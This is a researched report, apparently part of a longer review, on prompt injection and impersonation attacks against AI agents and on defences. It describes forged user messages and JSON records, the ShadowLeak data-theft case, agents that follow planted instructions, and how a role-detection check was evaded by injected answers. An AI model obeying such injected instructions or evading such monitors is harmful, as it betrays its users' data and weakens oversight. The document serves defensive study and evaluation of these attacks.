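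Google sorted the injections by purpose. Some were pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Others were meant to give AI summaries extra context, promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several to delete files on the user's machine. Across repeated scans, Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no absolute numbers.

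Google has no category for impersonation, so a passage that posed as a system message to promote a shop would count as promotion. The search method may also miss good forgeries, because a fake user message with an ordinary request needn't contain any of the phrases the researchers looked for. Google acknowledges that its method may overlook uncommon wording.

Most of the malicious examples seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw few of the advanced methods security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using that research at scale. This suggests that elaborate forged conversations were also rare on these pages, although Google didn't count them.

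Damianakis and Psounis report that another large scan covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that scan. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint reported injections on live pages in the same week as Google.

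A March 2026 classification by the security company Unit 42, which covers injections on live websites, comes closer to recording forged sources. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, one category covers text that closes a JSON record and adds forged fields, and another includes cues of authority. The categories alone don't show how many attacks used these techniques or whether any worked.

### Confirmed malicious cases

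None of these sources documents a confirmed malicious attack that combined sender spoofing with prompt injection. Researchers carried out the disclosed attacks on products as demonstrations. The web scans found planted text, some of it malicious, but didn't establish that an agent had obeyed it or that anyone had suffered a loss.

Real cases could go unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which hidden instructions in an email made the agent send private data from the user's Gmail inbox to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or employer. There is no evidence of a public campaign against victims. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

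Impersonation would make an investigation even harder, because an agent that obeys an impostor uses the real user's account and its actions may look normal. An investigator would need a record of what the model read, as well as what it did, to discover the forgery.

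## Trials of defences

Developers can defend an agent against forged requests at several points. They can train the model to recognise where text comes from, monitor its activations for signs that it has misidentified the source, or check the sender's account in ordinary code before the model reads the message. They can also assume that some forgeries will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. A defence at one of these points may do nothing at the others, so a single success rate for "prompt injection" may not reveal a weakness to forged identities.

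### Training the model to resist injections

Models learn the instruction hierarchy through training, and OpenAI has since added an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to that training. GPT-Red writes injections, and the model learns to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in GPT-Red's tests, compared with 96.23% previously. It also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override system or developer instructions.

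OpenAI used the same general approach for training and testing, so Astra may have partly learned GPT-Red's attack patterns. The security company Gray Swan ran a more independent test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena, which covers coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the results. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

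| Model | Reported by Anthropic, July 2026 | Reported by OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different rates in the two columns, so the two tests evidently differed in their attacks or settings. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. OpenAI also ran Astra with its safeguards on. The Anthropic figures predate Claude Opus 5.5.

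The number of attempts matters because a real attacker can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. For 15 attempts, the formula gives a success rate of about 3%, a little above the 2.0% that Anthropic reported.

VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If all the test scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would have broken practically every one, so some must have been much harder than others. How safe the model appears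 can therefore depend on which scenarios are tested and how many attempts the attacker makes.

Newer models do better on similar tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

These rates don't show how well the models handle impersonation. OpenAI describes the Gray Swan attacks by their setting and intended harm, such as data theft or unauthorised payments, but gives no separate rate for attacks that pose as the user. The Anthropic figures are also overall rates.

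A low attack success rate may again reflect a general reluctance to take harmful actions. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate in the Gray Swan comparison, but it obeyed the forged user in every run of Edelman and colleagues' testbed, where most requests were ordinary.

OpenAI also tested how models respond to messages from other agents. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. That is a large improvement, but an agent has little reason to trust an unsanctioned message board, so a harder test would put the same instructions in a message that seemed to come from the agent's own orchestrator.

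Edelman and colleagues accept that future training on forged conversations might stop their attacks completely, but they consider this solution brittle because a model may learn to resist the examples without learning to rely on the real markers. Their fine-tuned copies of Qwen support this concern, since each resisted the cue it was trained on but remained vulnerable to the other.

### Marking text from outsiders

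Developers can also make the source of a text more obvious to the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt. If the mark that separates them is always the same, an attacker may learn to imitate it, for example by writing what looks like the end of the untrusted passage. A random mark is harder to imitate because the attacker can't know it in advance.

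In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi and colleagues tested random marks as a defence against forged records. They added a random six-character code to the name of every field in a JSON record and told the model to trust only fields with the right code. For web pages, they replaced sequential element numbers with random identifiers. They compared these marks with sanitisation, which strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from text that outsiders can write. The results cover six models.

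| | No defence | Random codes | Sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged JSON records succeed | 31.3–43.3% | 0–3.0% | 0–3.0% |
| Forged page elements succeed | 33.3–100% | 0%, or 60–100% if the attacker has the right code | 0–26.7% |
| Correct answers on JSON without an attack | 81.2–84.8% | 74.1–83.9% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Correct answers on web pages without an attack | 97.8–100% | 97.8–100% | 67.2–80.6% |

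Both defences stopped nearly all the forged JSON records, but sanitisation made the models much worse at their ordinary tasks. Web addresses and file paths contain many of the characters that sanitisation removes.

On JSON, the random codes stopped the forgeries even when the attacker had the correct code, so secrecy can't explain the whole effect. The added instruction to trust only certain fields may have made the models more careful in general. On web pages, however, an attacker with the right identifier succeeded at least 60% of the time, so the protection depended on keeping the identifier secret.

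The codes helped less when an agent had to complete whole tasks. On AgentDojo, attacks with forged data succeeded against a GPT-5.2 agent 49.1% of the time without extra defences and 28.7% of the time with random codes. Many requests involve a whole list, such as adding up all recent payments. An attacker can insert a fake payment into the list, and the agent includes it in the total even though its fields lack the right code. The codes reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks only slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%.

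Choi and colleagues tested these marks on forged data but not on forged user messages. The closest evidence on forged user messages comes from Edelman and colleagues, who compared data formats and found that YAML escaping stopped their attack on Opus 5 but not on GPT-5.4.

### Giving every word a role

In an ordinary chat template, the role appears once, at the start of a message. The model must infer that the role still applies hundreds of words later. Several research groups have tried to make the role available at every word.

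Edelman and colleagues cite two proposals for role embeddings, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and Ackerman. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a role embedding adds a second list to it that depends only on the role. The word "send" therefore enters the network as different numbers in a user message than in a tool result. In a related method, Wang and colleagues leave gaps in the numbering of token positions, which helps the model detect where a message ends.

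Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and give each role a separate stream. The streams run side by side like columns in a table, and the model reads and writes a row at a time. Each stream counts its own positions from zero, and a token's starting representation is:

x(h, t) = Embed(token at position t in stream h) + e(h)

The first term represents the token itself, and e(h) is a list of numbers that the model learns for stream h. A token in any stream can draw on earlier positions in all the other streams, so the model can still use what the user wrote when it answers.

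Su and colleagues trained two small models this way, and two more on the same conversations in the usual single stream. They started from base models with no safety training and used no attacks in training, so any difference in resistance should come from the format. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer broke an instruction in the system prompt.

| Attack benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
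|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust (direct) | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf (direct) | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ-ID (indirect) | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |

Separate streams cut the success rate of the indirect attacks by 34 to 39 percentage points, with little or no loss in the models' ability to follow instructions. They hardly helped on Gandalf, where an attacker can try repeatedly to extract one secret. Attack success rates above 40% would be unacceptable in a product, but these were small models with little training, so the comparison between formats matters more than the absolute rates.

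The experiment doesn't show whether streams would protect a user from a forged tool result. The models had streams for the system prompt, the user and the assistant, and the researchers put the attacks, including the indirect ones, in the user stream. The tests therefore measured how well the system prompt held up against text in the user stream. An agent would need another stream for tool results, and would have to ignore text there that sounds like its user.

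None of the studies of role embeddings, position gaps or streams tested forged role markers, according to Edelman and colleagues. An attacker can't change the embedding or stream that the software assigns, but an attacker can't change an ordinary role label either, and forgeries still fool the models. Repeating the label at every word should make it easier for models to learn, and a test with forged conversations would show whether they then rely on it.

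### Detecting that the model has mistaken a role

The software that runs a model assigns each message a role. If it could detect which role the model has inferred, it could stop the agent when the two roles differ. Edelman and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

In the first trial, the user quoted a passage from a tool result the agent had read and asked the agent whether the passage came from the user. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B named the wrong source for every injection, all of which had already fooled them, but made no such errors in clean conversations. Each condition had 1,000 conversations.

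Attackers can evade this defence by telling the model how to answer when asked where a passage came from. The researchers added a sentence to the injections telling the model to attribute any passage to a tool if asked. Gemma then named the wrong source for almost none of the injections, and Qwen for only 25%. Because the defence relies on these wrong answers to detect injections, it missed most of the attacks. Asking about every part of every tool result would also take a lot of computing.

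The second method applies a linear probe to the model's activations, which adds very little computation. Edelman and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish tool results from user and assistant text. The training conversations were artificial and contained no attacks. Their messages followed a realistic order but consisted of random tokens, so the words gave no clue to each message's role.

The probe gives each token in a tool result a score for how strongly the model seems to treat it as something other than tool output. The detector then uses the highest score in the message:

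score of a tool result = maximum score of its tokens

If that score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the message. Attackers could lower an average score by hiding a forged request in a long, harmless document, but the extra text doesn't lower the maximum.

A lower detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. The share of harmless messages flagged is the false-positive rate, and Edelman and colleagues compared detectors at rates from 0% to 1%. Even a 1% rate can be a nuisance, because a company whose agents read 10,000 harmless tool results a day would get 100 false alarms daily.

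The harmless test cases were 128 AgentDojo runs, 1,516 runs from the researchers' own testbed and 512 conversations from another dataset. The attacks ranged from text that sounded like a user to complete forged conversations. The researchers ran each attack eight times and kept only those that succeeded at least once, which left about 3,900 attacks for Gemma and 6,700 for Qwen.

On both models, the probe could catch more than 99% of these attacks without flagging any harmless case. It outperformed both probes trained directly on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 probes per model based on Ye and colleagues' method. It also caught every injection containing the sentence that had defeated the direct question.

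The probe had no false positives in roughly 2,150 harmless cases, but by the usual statistical rule its true false-positive rate could still be about one in 700. That result also used the threshold that worked best on the test data, whereas a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing the emails to be checked. In a separate check with a fixed threshold, however, the probe flagged none of 1,000 clean conversations.

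A more serious limitation is that the detector only detects role spoofing. If a model correctly identifies an instruction as tool output but follows it anyway, the perceived and actual roles match, so the detector does not flag it. The detector would probably also miss a fake sender field inside an email, because the model still treats the forged record as tool output. A stranger who uses the owner's display name in the chat channel already has the user role, so this produces no mismatch either.

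Edelman and colleagues do not report any attacks designed to deceive the probe. Someone with a copy of an open model could search for text that fools the model but keeps the probe's score low, and the failure of the direct question shows how much less effective a defence can become when attackers know about it. The probe needs the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can install it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes with Claude Opus 5, but to flag injected instructions rather than mismatched roles.

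### Checking the sender

Software could store the permanent account ID of an agent's owner and compare it with the ID on each incoming message before the model reads the message. This check would have stopped the impostor who took over the agent Ash by using the display name "Chris", without relying on Ash to remember earlier conversations.

A metadata envelope passes verified facts about the sender to the model. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a version for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The software wraps each incoming message in a record of its sender, channel, time and route. The model is instructed to trust only this record for the message's origin and authority, to treat display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted, and to ignore anything in them that resembles metadata.

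Maiti, who runs a security company, presents the envelope as the defence against the false Chris. This is plausible if the agent also knows its owner's account ID. But the paper matches defences to known attacks without reporting how often impostors succeeded before and after the defences were introduced. It also lists the complete envelope system as part of a planned move to new infrastructure. At the latest stage before that move, the agents had only written rules, so the company's 90 days of experience can't show how well envelopes stop impersonation.

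Maiti calls the written rule against lookalike metadata the most brittle of the design's four layers, because it depends on the model following instructions about what to trust. An attacker could put an imitation envelope in the body of a message. The models in Choi and colleagues' tests often accepted forged records beside genuine ones, so the rule may not be enough. Code that checks the real ID and rejects messages that don't match avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to decide which record is genuine.

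Digital signatures extend the check to agents from different organisations. A sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of a message, and the recipient's software verifies it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. Agents can authenticate themselves in a similar way when they open a connection. Neither Maiti nor Choi and colleagues measured how much signing or agent authentication reduces the success of injections.

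Even perfect authentication establishes only who sent a message. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the colleague's signature is valid for the whole message, including the stranger's words. The same applies when an honest agent passes on a command from a poisoned document, and to the GitHub comment that contained a fake maintainer comment.

Software could record the source of each passage separately, so that a stranger's text keeps its label when somebody forwards it. Keeping the label is difficult once a person or model has summarised or reworded the text.

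### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A permission check in code decides whether an action may go ahead, regardless of why the model attempts it. For example, a rule might allow an agent to share files only with addresses inside the company. A forged request that appears to come from the owner may convince the model to share a file with an outside address, but the rule will still block it because it checks only the address.

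Choi and colleagues tested several defences of this and other types against 108 forged-data attacks in AgentDojo, using a GPT-5.2 agent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took a harmful action or gave a false final answer.

| Defence | What it does | Forged data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
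| AlignmentCheck | Has a second model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first, then has separate agents carry it out | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Adds unpredictable codes to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and applies policies | 23.1% |
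| Progent | Checks each action against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence of untrusted data | 0% |

The 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time across all these set-ups, even without an added defence, so this test couldn't show much benefit from adding one.

Llama Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the forged data, which needn't contain anything that looks like a command. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, identifying the injected data as the problem in only one. The agent was still doing the user's task, so its actions looked appropriate to a model relying on the same false information.

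Progent did better because some of its policies restricted the exact details the attacker had changed, such as a recipient. Attacks succeeded when no policy covered the changed detail. The agent still completed 81.4% of its ordinary tasks. Progent and the two weaker versions of CaMeL differed only slightly, since their rates correspond to 24, 25 and 27 successful attacks out of 108.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The main model reads only trusted data, including the user's request, and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages and extracts the facts needed for the task, but it can't call tools. If a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email from Alice, the main model plans the steps, and the quarantined model finds the email and extracts the address. An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the main model.

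This separation doesn't stop forged data. The quarantined model can still treat a fake record as a message from Alice and return the attacker's address, which the main model then uses. CaMeL counters this by labelling each value with its source. The label stays with the value as it moves through the program, and a policy can prevent the agent from sending mail to an address that came from an untrusted email body.

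The normal version let 23.1% of attacks succeed, partly because the software dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug to CaMeL's developers, so the figure doesn't represent the intended design. The strict version also labels data that untrusted text has influenced indirectly. For example, if an agent sends a payment because an email contains the word "approved", the payment depends on the email even though it includes none of the email's text.

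Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the added defences. Choi and colleagues also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may have contributed to the drop in completed tasks. Many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on something it reads in an email, and the strict rules often can't distinguish these tasks from attacks.

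Maiti's design also runs agents in isolated containers, keeps their passwords and keys in a separate program, and uses network rules to allow connections only to approved addresses. These measures don't depend on the model's judgement, but they too are part of the planned system, so Maiti hasn't measured how they perform under attack. Network rules can't stop data from leaving through an approved service, as in the attack that sent a user's WhatsApp history out through WhatsApp.

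An agent can also ask its user to confirm important actions. In simulated workplaces with confusing tasks, OpenAI tested written instructions that told its models when to pause for approval. The rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The test didn't involve forged approvals. If the model decides whether the user has agreed, a forged user message could convince it that they have. Separate software that asks the user directly would be safer.

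### One forged request from an owner

Suppose an agent can read Dana's email and share her files. A stranger sends her an email containing a forged conversation in which "Dana" asks the agent to share a contract with an outside address. The real Dana has asked only for a summary of her new mail.

Training may be enough to make the model ignore the request if the forgery resembles attacks it was trained on, and this defence has almost no downside for Dana. The model may still accept a forgery that combines style and fake markers in a new way, especially because sharing a contract is an ordinary request. Stripping punctuation from the email could break the fake markers, but in Choi and colleagues' tests this also reduced correct answers about harmless JSON records by 10 to 17 percentage points.

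If the model treats the passage as a message from Dana, the role probe has a good chance of detecting the error. The probe uses a little computing and occasionally raises a false alarm. The stranger could avoid the probe by forging an email record with Dana's name in the sender field. The model would then correctly treat the text as tool output but might still attribute it to Dana.

An account check at the chat window does not stop the forged request, which arrived through the mail tool after the real Dana had opened the conversation from her own account. The check would stop the stranger from messaging the agent directly under Dana's name. It would also lock Dana out if she lost her account, so she would need another way to prove who she is. Verifying the email's sender would identify the stranger, unless a colleague had forwarded the email to Dana.

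The last check comes when the agent tries to share the contract. Code that forbids sharing outside the company blocks the action, however confidently the model attributes the request to Dana. The code would not stop a forged request to share the contract with a colleague who shouldn't see it, or a false statement in the summary of Dana's mail. It would also block a genuine request from Dana to send a contract to the address in a client's email. She could approve that exception herself, provided the approval screen showed the actual file and recipient rather than the model's explanation of why she wanted to send it.
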